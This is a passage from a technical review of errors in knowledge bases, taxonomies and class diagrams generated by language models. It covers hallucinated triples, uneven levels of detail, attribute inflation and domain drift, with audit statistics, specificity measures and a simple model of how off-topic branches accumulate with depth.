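| Domain | False | True | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 27.3% | 72.7% | 0% |
| Sports | 24.1% | 67.5% | 8.4% |
| Science | 23.8% | 70.6% | 5.6% |
| Business | 23.0% | 68.9% | 8.1% |
| Organizations | 20.0% | 72.2% | 7.8% |
| Persons | 19.3% | 74.2% | 6.5% |
| Locations | 17.5% | 75.7% | 6.8% |

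Ghosh and colleagues attribute the low scores for business and sports to the many numbers and time-sensitive facts in those domains. They suggest that politics has no "plausible" triples because political writing is polarized. A small sample is a simpler explanation, since the politics percentages are exactly what 8 true and 3 false triples would give.

A manual audit of the errors checked random triples until it had found 50 that could not be verified as correct. In 32 of these, the object was wrong but usually related to the right answer. One triple gives William McKinley, the US president who died in 1901, as the current representative of Ohio's 7th congressional district. According to the audit, he had represented the 17th.

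Another 9 triples had subjects that were nonexistent, ambiguous or obscure. The audit gives two examples, a British officer named John Stewart who died in 1811 and a woman named Chiara Ricciardone. Both are obscure and ambiguous rather than invented, so fewer than 9 of the 50 triples had invented subjects.

The last 9 had doubtful relations, as in (Connections, hasMethod, tt0078588), where *Connections* is a television series and the object is its ID in the film database IMDb. Ghosh and colleagues think these errors probably arose when the program merged relations with similar names. If so, GPT-4.1 may originally have produced a correct triple.

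The audit also tested consistency. If A is the spouse of B, then B is the spouse of A, but GPTKB v1.5 contains both directions for only 16% of its spouse triples. To check whether the model could supply the missing triples when asked, Ghosh and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 for 100 of them. It returned the expected spouse in 9% of cases, nothing in 13%, and a hallucinated answer in 78%. The test assumes that the original triple is correct, so if it is wrong, a correct answer to the reverse question counts as a failure. But if the answer conflicts with the original triple, at least one of them is false unless the person married more than once.

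Some family relations also link fictional characters to real people. The knowledge base lists Eliza Hamilton as the wife of the Alexander Hamilton in the musical, but her own entry describes the historical person. More than 4,000 triples have a mismatch of this kind.

Newer models have scored higher, but under different tests. For GPTKB 2.0, Hu and colleagues checked 200 random triples from GPT-5.1 by hand and found 94.5% true. In an earlier pilot with the same model, they checked 200 triples without descriptions of the subjects and found 83.5% true. The rise from 75% therefore reflects changes in procedure and evaluation as well as a better model.

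Giordano and Razniewski criticize the GPTKB evaluations for checking only a few triples against web searches whose results change over time. They instead built a fixed collection of documents about 10,000 subjects from Wikipedia. The documents supported 84.4% of the triples that GPT-5.4 generated with the GPTKB prompt, 88.7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 64.0% of Gemini 3 Flash's. Triples taken from Wikipedia itself scored only 91.5%, so the checking process accounts for part of the shortfall. A model can also achieve high precision by generating few triples. GPT-5 Nano scored 92.8%, but its output covered only 8.9% of the reference facts.

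### Real but missing from Wikidata

As the crawl for GPTKB v1.5 went deeper, a smaller share of the entities it reached were in Wikidata (43% per layer on average), but the accuracy of the triples did not fall noticeably. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1's knowledge extends well into obscure subjects. The sample may make that knowledge look somewhat better than it is, because the prompt suggests giving only 5 to 10 facts for an obscure subject, and these may be the easiest ones.

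Still, the finding is a strong argument against treating absence from Wikidata as an error, and GPTKB 2.0 provides a more direct test. Hu and colleagues found that 36.8% of 1,000 randomly chosen entities were missing from Wikidata. They checked these against web sources and confirmed that 90.5% exist, judged another 4.9% plausible, and found no evidence for the remaining 4.6%. Rejecting all 368 as invented would have been wrong for at least 333 of them.

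Absence is still a reason to look more closely, since the share without evidence was 2.0% in the sample of all entities.

### Errors in class diagrams

Software designers use class diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML) to show the kinds of things in a system, their attributes and the relations among them. A class diagram resembles a small ontology, and one type of arrow in it means is-a. In *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation*, Rahmanian, Khomh and colleagues (2026) studied errors in diagrams that a language model generated from written requirements.

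Researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 on 20 textbook-style exercises, each at temperatures of 0, 0.6 and 1.0. This model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so each of the 60 runs produced a reasoning trace and the code for a diagram. Two of the researchers examined 20 traces together to develop a list of error types. One researcher and a master's student then independently labeled the other 40. Their labels agreed well for mismatches between the reasoning and the diagram (an F1 of 94%), but less well for faults within the reasoning (62%).

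The final list has eleven types. The last column gives the closest of the five forms of hallucination described at the start of this section:

| Error type | Example | Closest form |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported entity | Suppliers in a movie shop whose description mentions none | Invented item |
| Unsupported relation | Requirements as parts of a project that only "uses" them | False relation |
| Over-specific detail | Date of birth, where the text says only "new patient information" | Unsupported value |
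| Missed requirement | Tables with rows but no columns | None (omission) |
| Dropped step | An account number in the reasoning but not the diagram | None (omission) |
| Fabricated code | A link between factory and machine that the reasoning did not plan | Invented item or relation |
| Contradiction | "Many order lines per product type" becomes "one" | Wrong value |
| Structural mismatch | A planned class for stock items becomes attributes of "Movie" | Wrong relation |
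| Speculative branch | Repeated reversals over whether to include a factory | None |
| Goal drift | Attention to the diagram's appearance instead of the requirements | None |
| Tool misuse | The symbol for a loose grouping used for a strict part-of relation | Wrong relation |

In DeepSeek-R1's 60 traces, the most common errors were contradiction (20.0% of errors), over-specific detail (15.0%), fabricated code (14.0%) and tool misuse (13.1%). Rahmanian and colleagues then ran the model on 120 other descriptions, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet labeling the errors and GPT-4o reviewing the labels. They also hand-labeled 20 traces from the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

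| Where the error arises | DeepSeek-R1, 60 traces | DeepSeek-R1, 120 traces | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 20 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between requirements and reasoning | 30.9% | 37.0% | 56.7% |
| Between reasoning and diagram | 48.2% | 41.7% | 5.8% |
| Within the reasoning | 20.9% | 21.3% | 37.5% |

The published figures imply about 7 errors per trace for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 for the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the hand-labeled runs. Mismatches between reasoning and diagram fell from about 3.4 per trace to 0.3, but departures from the requirements rose from about 2.2 to 3. With only 20 traces, all at temperature 1, the increase may be due to chance. The written reasoning may also differ from the computation that produced the diagram, so the table shows where errors become visible, which may not be where they begin.

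The study's definition of "hallucination" is broader than the five forms. It includes omissions, which make a diagram less complete but add nothing false, and reasoning errors that may not appear in the diagram. The study also judges each item against the exercise text rather than the real world. Movie shops have suppliers, so "Supplier" would be a good node in a general taxonomy of commerce. Because the diagrams contain no outside identifiers, the study's list has no type for invented identifiers.

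A second experiment tested ways to prevent errors. Three models built on Qwen3 generated diagrams for 13 new cases, and Rahmanian and colleagues compared them with expert solutions. Relations always scored lower than classes and attributes, with an F1 between 67.5% and 86.2% depending on the model and prompt. Adding rules to the prompt, such as requiring a quotation from the text to justify each class, raised the overall F1 by an average of 4.0 percentage points. A later review that compared the reasoning with the diagram did not consistently raise it further.

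A model can quote text that does not support its claim. In the earlier traces, DeepSeek-R1 often repeated a passage from the exercise and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from it. In one case, it quoted a statement that projects create and use work products, then treated the requirements as part of the project.

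## Uneven levels of detail

A taxonomy can be hard to use even when all its items are real and all its is-a links are true, because its nodes may differ too much in how general they are. This fault, called inconsistent specificity, takes three forms.

Siblings in a taxonomy can differ in generality. Noy and McGuinness write that all siblings must be equally general, like sections at the same level of a book, except for the main divisions at the root. In their example, "white wine" and "Chardonnay" should not both sit directly under "wine", because white wine is the more general concept.

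Branches can differ in depth. A model may divide "dairy goats" into four further levels and leave "fiber goats" undivided. Some of this unevenness is legitimate, since some subjects have more established kinds than others. But Noy and McGuinness treat a category with only one child as a possible sign of a modeling problem or a gap, and a category with more than a dozen children as a sign that intermediate categories may be missing.

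A hierarchy can also be too coarse or too fine for its purpose, even when its level of detail is consistent. A factory that prints wine labels has little use for a separate class of white wines, but a guide to matching wine with food needs one. *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025) offers a test for excess detail. The designer lists the questions that the ontology has to answer and writes a query for each. Any class or relation that no query uses is "superfluous".

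Checking whether a node is true does not reveal these faults. "Saanen does in their second lactation" passes the all-and-some test under "dairy goats", and the animals exist. But its siblings are "Saanen" and "European dairy breeds", so the three nodes overlap, and anyone who counts them as three kinds of dairy goat counts some animals three times. Davidson and colleagues' program samples nodes to determine what training data to write. If it sampled these siblings equally, at least two thirds of the resulting data would be about Saanens.

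### How separate calls produce uneven levels

Each request in Funk and colleagues' program includes the node, its parent and the seed concept, but nothing about other branches. The model may therefore divide "dairy goats" into breeds such as "Saanen", but divide "fiber goats" into "mohair goats" and "cashmere goats" and leave the breeds for the next level. Each list is reasonable by itself, but together they put "Saanen" at the same level as "mohair goats". Davidson and colleagues' shared plan for each level is meant to prevent this. *ReLTEx* shows the model the node's existing children as examples of the right level, which helps only if the node already has some.

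The wording of the prompt adds to the problem. Asking for the most important subcategories, or for a fixed number of them as *ReLTEx* does, implies that some exist. Funk and colleagues partly avoid this by first asking whether there are any, but one mistaken "yes" is enough to add a level.

Their published statistics contain many of the warning signs that Noy and McGuinness describe. In the animal hierarchy from GPT-3.5, 174 of the 401 concepts with children (43%) have exactly one child. For plants, the figure is 237 of 640 (37%). The seed "music" has 31 direct children, while "animals" has two. These counts do not show which nodes are wrong, and the insertion search may have created some of the single-child nodes by moving concepts elsewhere.

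### Attribute inflation

When a concept has no established subcategories left, a model can keep listing new ones through attribute inflation, which means piling qualifiers onto a name. Funk and colleagues give examples from GPT-3.5, including "Underwater Resource Management Games" and a type of closing keynote speech with four qualifiers, one of which is "Scalability-focused". They describe such concepts as irrelevant, though not outright wrong.

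Requiring every class to be true does not settle how detailed a taxonomy should be. For example, ten independent qualifiers for goats, such as "young", "horned" and "prize-winning", can combine in 1,023 ways, and every combination is a true kind of goat if at least one goat fits it. Noy and McGuinness warn against creating a subclass for each additional restriction. Their wine ontology has classes for red, white and rosé wine, which people in the trade distinguish, but none for "delicate wine" or "moderate wine".

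Funk and colleagues included the phrases "generally accepted" and "most important" in their prompts partly to discourage inflation, but found that wording alone was not enough. Giving the model the whole path from the root seemed to make inflation worse, possibly because the model continues the pattern of increasingly long names in the path.

Funk and colleagues use "esoteric" for coherent concepts that cover too few things and matter too little in everyday life to belong in the hierarchy. These concepts became more common with depth and appeared sooner in loosely organized subjects such as activities than in subjects such as animals. Funk and colleagues found no prompt that excluded esoteric concepts without also removing many useful ones. For most seeds, they stopped asking for subcategories at a fixed depth of two to four levels, and they suggest removing any remaining esoteric concepts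 by hand.

Other systems use different stopping rules. *Enriching Taxonomies Using Large Language Models* (2026) allows new nodes at most one level below the deepest node of the original taxonomy. This limits the total depth, but a shallow branch can still grow by several levels. *ReLTEx* trains a small classifier on the existing taxonomy to score each new link. A branch continues only if enough children pass the classifier and their average score is not too far below the average one level up. The benchmark runs did not expand newly generated nodes, so they did not test this rule.

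### Frequency thresholds of 5, 10 and 20

Funk and colleagues' frequency threshold, the number of answers in 100 that must begin with a token for the program to keep it, also affects how far a branch grows. They built the goat hierarchy at three settings:

| Threshold | Most first tokens that can qualify | Result below "Show Goats" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | Nothing |
| 10 | 10 | Nodes such as "Nigerian Dwarf Show Goats" and "Toggenburg Show Goats" |
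| 5 | 20 | A further level, with nodes such as "Show Quality Nigerian Dwarf Goats" and "Coat color/pattern" |

At 10, the new nodes are real but add little, since they combine a breed with a use. At 5, one new node nearly repeats its parent, and "Coat color/pattern" is not a kind of goat. Funk and colleagues prefer 20 for goats.

A higher threshold removes strange nodes because the model rarely begins a list with them. It can also remove real ones, because the count measures only how readily the model names something first. A breed whose name opens 8 lists in 100 passes a threshold of 5 but fails at 10, unless it also appears later in a list that begins with a more common name. The problem is worst for nodes with many equally prominent children. If thirty breeds with different first tokens were equally likely to open the list, each would open about three lists in 100 on average, so most would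 miss even the lowest threshold and chance would decide which ones passed.

As a rule of thumb, Funk and colleagues recommend values near 5 for subjects with a widely accepted structure, such as animals, and near 20 for subjects with a looser structure. They chose these values by inspection and did not count the good and bad nodes at each setting, so the comparison shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

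### Measuring specificity

If a generated node matches one in an expert reference, the simplest measure of its specificity is the matched node's depth, the number of links between it and the root. The spread of these depths among siblings then shows how uneven their level of detail is. If four siblings all have matches at depth 3, the standard deviation is 0. If their matches are at depths 2, 3, 3 and 6, it is 1.5.

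Counting links works only if every link covers about the same distance in meaning. Resnik (1995), in *Using Information Content to Evaluate Semantic Similarity in a Taxonomy*, gives counterexamples from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. One link leads from "rabbit ears" up to "television antenna", and one link leads from "phytoplankton" up to the much broader "living thing". In the Gene Ontology, according to *Biases in the Experimental Annotations of Protein Function*, the term for transporting glucose across a membrane is 10 levels deep and the term for transporting tryptophan is 14, though each concerns a single nutrient.

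Depth also reflects how much attention specialists have given to a branch. In a dairy association's reference, "Saanen" might be at depth 5 and "Angora" at depth 2, although both are goat breeds. A generated list that puts them side by side would then look uneven when it is not. The measure also leaves out unmatched items, including many produced by attribute inflation, because they have no depth in the reference.

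Resnik proposed information content as an alternative. He used it to measure how similar two concepts are, but it also measures how specific one concept is:

information content of c = −log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that a noun drawn at random from a collection of texts refers to c or to anything below it. An occurrence of "dime" therefore counts toward "dime", "coin" and every concept above them. The root has a probability of 1 and an information content of 0, and the value never falls on the way down. Suppose a collection mentions goats 1,000 times. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit:

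| Node | Mentions | p | Information content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goats | 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits |
| European dairy breeds | 250 | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |
| Saanen | 100 | 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| Saanen does in their second lactation | 2 | 0.002 | 9.0 bits |

The last node stands out clearly from the two above it, wherever an expert tree would place it.

Information content has its own bias, because it scores whatever people write about most as general. In a collection of Swiss dairy journals, Saanens might account for half of all mentions, which would reduce the breed's score to 1 bit. *AIGO*, a paper on comparing gene annotations, notes that the measure is sensitive to such bias and that its values can change over time. A node that the texts never mention, whether a rare breed or an invented one, also gets no finite score.

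Another version needs no texts. *Improving Correlation with Human Judgments by Integrating Semantic Similarity with Second-Order Vectors* (2016) describes a measure by Sánchez and colleagues that uses only the shape of the taxonomy:

information content of c = −log [(leaves below c ÷ subsumers of c + 1) ÷ (all leaves + 1)]

A leaf is a node without children, and a node's subsumers are its ancestors and itself. Suppose a reference has 99 leaves, 30 of them below "European dairy breeds", which has three subsumers. That node scores −log₂((30 ÷ 3 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1)), or 3.2 bits. "Saanen", as a leaf, scores −log₂(1 ÷ 100), or 6.6 bits. But every leaf gets 6.6 bits, which brings back the bias toward well-studied branches. If the specialists had never divided "pet goats", it would count as just as specific as "Saanen".

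### Scores from a model judge

*TaxoAdapt* (Kargupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade specificity instead. The system organizes the papers of a research conference. GPT-4o-mini writes the first level, and Llama 3.1 8B sorts the papers into it. The program divides a leaf only if at least 40 papers collect there, and adds children to a node only if more than 40 of its papers fit none of the existing children. In both cases, Llama suggests a subtopic for each paper, using a prompt that includes the node's ancestors and any existing children, and GPT-4o-mini groups the suggestions into new nodes.

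This removes the pressure to invent subcategories for an empty topic. It also makes depth depend on how popular a research topic is, so branches differ in depth by design.

The tests covered 7,042 papers from four conferences, with separate taxonomies for tasks, methods, datasets, evaluation methods and applications. GPT-4o gave two scores for specificity. Path granularity measures whether each child is more specific than its parent, and sibling coherence measures whether siblings form a coherent set at one level of detail. Sibling coherence, which bears more directly on uneven siblings, came out as follows for three of the conferences, on a scale of 0 to 100:

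| Method | EMNLP 2022 (language) | EMNLP 2024 (language) | ICRA 2020 (robotics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini without papers | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini prompted with papers | 33.9 | 29.7 | 32.5 |
| Term clustering without a language model | 33.9 | 59.4 | 54.2 |
| TaxoAdapt | 82.9 | 77.9 | 91.6 |

GPT-4o-mini produced less coherent siblings when it was simply given the papers than when it had none. The grouping step seems to matter most, since TaxoAdapt's scores for the two language conferences fell to 69.3 and 62.2 without it. On 1,000 biology papers, TaxoAdapt's advantage over GPT-4o-mini without papers was smaller, at 72.8 against 63.0.

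There is little evidence that GPT-4o can recognize uneven siblings. One person checked its grades on TaxoAdapt's output and agreed on 90% of 30 paths, but on only 70% of 10 sibling sets. For the sibling sets, the evaluator could choose only "reasonable" or "strongest" coherence, so the check could not show whether GPT-4o recognizes a bad set. *EvoTaxo* (2026) reports reasonably good agreement in a better test, where one annotator and GPT-4o-mini graded 30 sibling sets on the same scale of 1 to 5. *Beyond True or False* (2025) uses a scale of 1 to 4, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

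### Comparisons with expert trees

In *SC-Taxo*, Cai, Niu and colleagues (2026) call the mixing of levels of detail "granularity misalignment". In their example, "Python Code" appears beside "Faster R-CNN", an algorithm that finds objects in images. They attribute such errors mainly to methods that generate nodes in isolation or rely on shallow similarity measures.

Their system builds two trees from the same papers. One comes from grouping the papers by embedding similarity and has no labels, and the other consists of concepts that a language model extracts from the abstracts. Four rounds then combine them:

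1. The program drops concepts whose papers are scattered across many groups.
2. It labels each group with its most representative remaining concept.
3. The model rewrites each heading with the root, the parent and the group's papers in the prompt.
4. The model adds missing siblings, with the existing ones in the prompt and an instruction to avoid overlap and mismatched detail.

A final stage prunes weak or redundant nodes and checks depth and numbers of children.

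Cai and colleagues compared the generated taxonomies with expert ones from survey articles using two calculated scores, rather than having a person or a model grade specificity. The first score is based on the number of edits needed to turn the generated tree into the expert one. It was 28.7 out of 100, compared with 23.8 for the best earlier method. The second score takes pairs of papers and compares how deep the narrowest category containing both is in each tree. For example, two papers on Saanen milk might share a category at depth 3 in the expert tree but only at depth 1 in the generated one. The gain on this score was slight, 75.3 compared with 74.7. Without the sibling round, the scores fell to 24.7 and 65.9, which suggests that showing siblings to the model helps.

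The comparison with earlier methods is less secure. The scores Cai and colleagues give for those methods are identical to the ones Zhu, Liao and colleagues (2025) reported from their own tests in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Taxonomy Generation for Scientific Papers via LLM-Guided Multi-Aspect Clustering*. Zhu, Liao and colleagues ran their own method with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. Cai and colleagues do not name their model, so a stronger model may explain part of the gain.

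Models from 2026 still divide topics unevenly. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave models the papers cited in 72 surveys and asked for a taxonomy. In GPT-5.6-sol's output, 43.5% of the lowest categories held a single paper, compared with 17.0% in the experts' taxonomies and 5.1% in Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Yet all the models' trees were shallower on average than the experts'.

Asking for more levels did not solve the problem. When the prompt set a target depth, the older GPT-5 matched the experts' average depth, but 66.7% of its lowest categories then held only one paper. Its chance-corrected agreement with the experts' grouping of papers fell from 29.0% to 14.7%. Low agreement alone is weak evidence of a bad taxonomy, because two people who organized ten of the surveys scored only 22.9% against each other on the same measure. The rise in single-paper categories is stronger evidence,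 because it shows that much of the added depth came from splitting topics into fragments.

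## Leaving the domain

The branch from "Alpine" to "slalom" in the goat hierarchy is an example of domain drift, in which generated nodes leave the subject set by the root concept or the prompt. Neither looking up "slalom" nor comparing it with its parent, "Alpine skiing", reveals the problem.

"Drift" has two other common meanings. In machine learning, it often means that the data change after a model is trained. A fraud detector trained on payments from 2020, for example, may do worse in 2026 because people pay differently. In ontology research, drift usually means that a concept changes from one version of an ontology to the next. *Concept drift and how to identify it* points out that most systems oversimplify by treating their vocabularies as stable over time. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) cites two tools, SemaDrift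 and OntoDrift, that measure such changes.

Domain drift happens between the root and the leaves of a single hierarchy, and the hierarchy doesn't have to change over time. Researchers have no agreed name for it. Funk and colleagues use the term "domain switches", while *KGPrune* (2024), which describes a tool for extracting parts of Wikidata, uses "topical drift". *ReLTEx* uses "semantic drift", which is also SemaDrift's term for changes between versions. In *On the Semantics of Concept Drift*, Fokkens, ter Braake and colleagues note that academic fields disagree even about what a concept is, which makes it harder to build on work from other fields.

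### Short names in the wrong sense

Early versions of Funk and colleagues' procedure led GPT-3.5 from "tree" to "apple" and from "apple" to "iPad". In a list of trees, "apple" is short for "apple tree". By itself, it is also the name of a company. Two of their other chains went wrong in the same way:

| Chain | Meaning in the first link | Meaning in the second link |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, apple, iPad | The apple tree | The company |
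| Tree, olive, stuffed olives | The olive tree | The fruit |
| Reusable bottle, glass, tempered glass | A glass bottle | The material |

An olive is a kind of tree and a stuffed olive is a kind of olive, but a stuffed olive is not a kind of tree, because "olive" means the tree in the first link and the fruit in the second. Transitivity holds only if the middle term keeps its meaning. Each link can pass when checked separately, but asking whether a stuffed olive is a tree exposes the error.

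GPT-3.5 also placed "water" under "drink" and then "river" under "water". Funk and colleagues put this in a separate, rarer group because "water" is not an abbreviated name. The cause still seems related, since "water" means much more than the drink.

Adding the root, the parent and descriptions to the prompts helped because each removes a different ambiguity. The root rules out meanings from other subjects, so "Alpine" in a hierarchy of animals is unlikely to mean skiing. It could still mean the Alpine goat, the Alpine ibex or the alpine newt, and the parent "dairy goats" leaves only the goat. A description states the intended meaning, which helps when the parent's name is ambiguous too.

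Funk and colleagues did not test why the rest of the ancestry added little, but a likely reason is that it mostly repeats information already in the root and the parent. Once the prompt includes goats and dairy goats, adding "European dairy breeds" hardly narrows the meaning of "Alpine".

A test in *ReLTEx* suggests that too much context can make a model's suggestions worse. The test hid 52 concepts from an environmental taxonomy and prompted Mistral 7B, a small open model, to suggest children for the remaining nodes. The accepted suggestions included 18 of the hidden concepts when the prompt gave the path from the root and the node's existing children, 9 when it gave everything below the parent, and 6 when it gave the whole taxonomy. The test measured recovered concepts rather than drift, and it did not include a prompt that gave the parent without the rest of the path.

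### True relations that lead away

A crawl that collects facts can leave its subject even when every fact is true. The ruins of Babylon are in Iraq, and Iraq has a central bank, so two true triples lead from the ancient city to an institution founded in 1947. Giordano and Razniewski report that Llama 4 Scout produced that bank in a crawl about ancient Babylon, though it may have reached it by another route. The bank is in the right region but almost 2,500 years too late. The same kind of drift occurs when a model substitutes present-day words for historical ones.

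Domain drift is older than language models. Tagarev, Toloşi and Alexiev (2015), in *Domain-Specific Modeling*, wanted a list of food and drink terms for a project on European cultural heritage. They collected everything below Wikipedia's category "Food and drink", which gave them 887,523 categories, about 80% of all those in the English Wikipedia. One chain runs through "Food politics", "Water and politics" and "Water and the environment" to "Water management", and soon reaches rivers and lakes. This happens because Wikipedia's category links are looser than is-a links (food politics is not a kind of food), so each link can lead further from food.

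Stricter links do not solve the problem if the crawl can also go upward. In *Relevant Entity Selection*, Jarnac, Couceiro and Monnin (2023) searched Wikidata for concepts related to 455 computing terms. For each term, their program found the classes it belongs to, then followed subclass links down from those classes. From Microsoft SharePoint, the program reached "content management system", which is relevant, but also "dating app". Both are kinds of software, so the links may be correct, but the step up to a broader class had widened the subject. The 455 terms led to 2.6 million nodes. Funk and colleagues never asked GPT-3.5 for more general concepts because they saw the same risk.

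In Jarnac and colleagues' labeled sample, a depth limit could not separate relevant nodes from irrelevant ones, because both occurred at every depth from one to four. A limit that kept all the relevant nodes had a precision of only 23%. Small classifiers did better, especially when their input included the nodes along the path. One type of classifier had an F1 of 77% with the path and 62% with only the starting term and the node being tested. The version without the path lacked even the parent, so this result is consistent with Funk and colleagues' finding about ancestry.

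The boundary of a domain is partly a choice. In the same sample, the annotators rejected some network protocols because they belonged to a different network layer from the starting term, although both were clearly about computing. *KGPrune*, which presents the method as a web application, acknowledges that the learned boundary may not suit other uses.

### How small departures add up

A simple model shows why depth matters. Suppose that each step from parent to child leaves the domain with probability e, and that a branch never returns after leaving. A node at depth d is inside the domain only if all d steps stayed inside, so on average:

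share inside at depth d = (1 − e)^d

If e is 5%, the share is 0.95^10, or about 60%, at depth 10 and about 36% at depth 20. At the same depths, the shares are about 90% and 82% if e is 1%, and about 35% and 12% if e is 10%.

The formula assumes that e is the same at every depth, which is doubtful because names and prompts change with depth. It also gives an average over many hierarchies. In a single hierarchy, one departure just below the root can take a large branch out of the domain, while the same error further down affects only a few nodes.

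It is reasonable to assume that branches of a taxonomy never return to the domain after leaving it, since nothing below "iPad" is likely to be a tree. The assumption is less reasonable for a crawl of facts, because the central bank's entry mentions Iraq, and Iraq's entry may mention Babylon. If a proportion e of the steps from inside the domain lead out and a proportion q of the steps from outside lead back in, the share inside eventually settles at q ÷ (q + e), which is half when both are 5%.

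The model also assumes that nodes outside the domain have as many children as nodes inside it. Let r be the ratio between the two numbers, so that r = 2 means twice as many children outside. Starting with one unit inside and none outside, the relative amounts at each new level are:

inside at d + 1 = (1 − e) × inside at d

outside at d + 1 = r × outside at d + e × inside at d

With e at 5%, the share inside is:

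| Children of outside nodes | Depth 5 | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (r = 0) | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Half as many (r = 0.5) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Equally many (r = 1) | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| Half as many again (r = 1.5) | 56% | 10% | 0.1% |

The departure rate is the same in every row, so what happens after a departure matters at least as much as how often departures occur. A program can tolerate a fair number of departures if it stops expanding nodes that are outside the domain.

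The share of relevant categories in Tagarev and colleagues' data fell faster with depth than the model with equal branching predicts. After an expert removed the irrelevant categories, at least half remained at level 7 but fewer than a tenth at level 11. If e were constant and r were 1, at least a third should have remained at level 11. Branches outside the domain may have multiplied faster than those inside it, since sport and academia are broader subjects than food, or departures from the domain may have become more frequent with depth.

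*ReLTEx* gives a rough idea of e for language models. Three annotators judged 90% to 100% of the accepted children correctly placed, depending on the model and the taxonomy. Probably fewer nodes left the domain than were misplaced. For example, one error put "overfishing" under "marine pollution", which is the wrong parent but still an environmental topic. These figures cover a single step, after a classifier had filtered the suggestions.

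### Crawls that end and crawls that don't

If a language model's knowledge of a topic is limited, a crawl that stays on the topic should eventually run out of new names. In *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, Giordano and Razniewski tested this by adapting the GPTKB method to three topics: ancient Babylon, the television series *The Big Bang Theory*, and the DAX 40, an index of German shares. Their prompt asked for an empty list if a subject was off topic, and a second prompt told the language model to queue only relevant named entities. In terms of the model above, these instructions are meant to reduce r to zero.

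They then varied the starting entity, temperature, language and model, using Babylon as the topic. They stopped runs that were still going after 96 hours.

| Model and setting | Runs that ended | Average entities | Average deepest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, Babylon | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, *The Big Bang Theory* | 10 of 10 | 163 | 11 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, DAX 40 | 10 of 10 | 274 | 8 |
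| GPT-4.1-mini, ten starting entities | 10 of 10 | 1,683 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, temperature 1 | 10 of 10 | 1,706 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, ten languages | 7 of 10 | 3,896 | 19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 21 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 24 |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 6 |

Only the runs in Italian, German and French did not finish. They mainly produced near-synonyms. For example, the Italian run went from "government of Elam" to "government of Elam during the Babylonian period". This resembles attribute inflation more than domain drift, because Elam was a neighbor of Babylonia and the names stay close to the topic. The amount of text available in a language does not explain the result, since the runs in English, Spanish and Russian all finished.

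The three models that never finished went wrong in different ways. Llama 4 Scout produced off-topic entities such as the central bank, along with Wikidata-style identifiers, many of them invented. DeepSeek-R1 accepted phrases such as "section of Babylon" as names. Teuken 7B looped, creating a new entity each time it added another syllable to "Nabu-mukin-zeri-mu-mu-mu", and its badly formatted answers repeatedly broke the extraction. Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 collected more than a hundred times as many entities as the models that finished but did not go much deeper, so a limit on depth would have done little to contain them.

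Giordano and Razniewski gave examples of off-topic entities but did not count them, and they did not measure factual accuracy. A crawl that ends may still contain many false or irrelevant facts, and the Italian run shows that a crawl can continue for days while staying near its subject.

A crawl that doesn't finish in 96 hours might also still finish later. In November 2026, Giordano and colleagues reported that a crawl about Germany with Gemma 4 26B ended on its own after 6.3 days, with 29,423 entities. Their tool, GPTKB Studio, shows how many items are in the queue. This number rises and then falls in a healthy run. In a degenerate run, it keeps growing and the log fills with near-duplicate names.

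They also repeated some of the Babylon runs. With Llama 3.3 70B, the German and Italian crawls both ended within three hours, with or without the newer method for merging duplicate entities, so the change of model may be the reason. But gpt-oss-120b, which had finished in about an hour in 2025, was still running when it reached a six-hour limit. Without the merging step, it produced about 24 triples per explored entity, compared with roughly 6 in 2025. Whether a crawl ends therefore depends on the rest of the setup as well as the model.

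The 2025 study suggests that a crawl with no set topic, if stopped at layer n, should have finished any topic it reached by layer n − 20, because each topic in the study ended within about 20 layers. The GPTKB crawls of 2024 and 2025 stopped at layer 10, too early for this rule to show that they finished any topic.

### Looking for the root among the ancestors

Watching the queue reveals runaway growth, but finding the nodes that have left the domain requires a reference. The following test uses the reference's own hierarchy:

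1. Find the reference's entry for the root of the domain, here "goat".
2. Match each generated node to an entry, using its parent and description as well as its name. Set unmatched nodes aside as unknown.
3. Follow the is-a links upward from the matched entry and collect all its ancestors. If the entry is an individual, such as Flora, follow its instance-of link first. Skip entries already visited, because some references contain loops.
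4. Pass the node if the root is the matched entry or one of its ancestors. Otherwise, fail it.
5. For each depth of the generated hierarchy, divide the number of failures by the number of matched nodes and plot the result.

The broader categories above "Alpine skiing" include skiing and winter sports but not "goat", so it fails the test. "Angora" under "dairy goats" passes because an Angora is a goat, even though the parent is wrong. The test finds nodes outside the domain, but finding wrong parents within it requires a separate check.

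Searching upward also reaches far fewer nodes than listing everything below the root. Jarnac and colleagues' 455 computing terms led up to only 1,507 nodes in Wikidata, compared with the 2.6 million their program reached searching downward.

Here are some invented results for a goat hierarchy:

| Depth | Nodes | Unmatched | Pass | Fail | Failing share of matched nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
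| 2 | 20 | 2 | 17 | 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 60 | 15 | 36 | 9 | 20% |
| 4 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50% |

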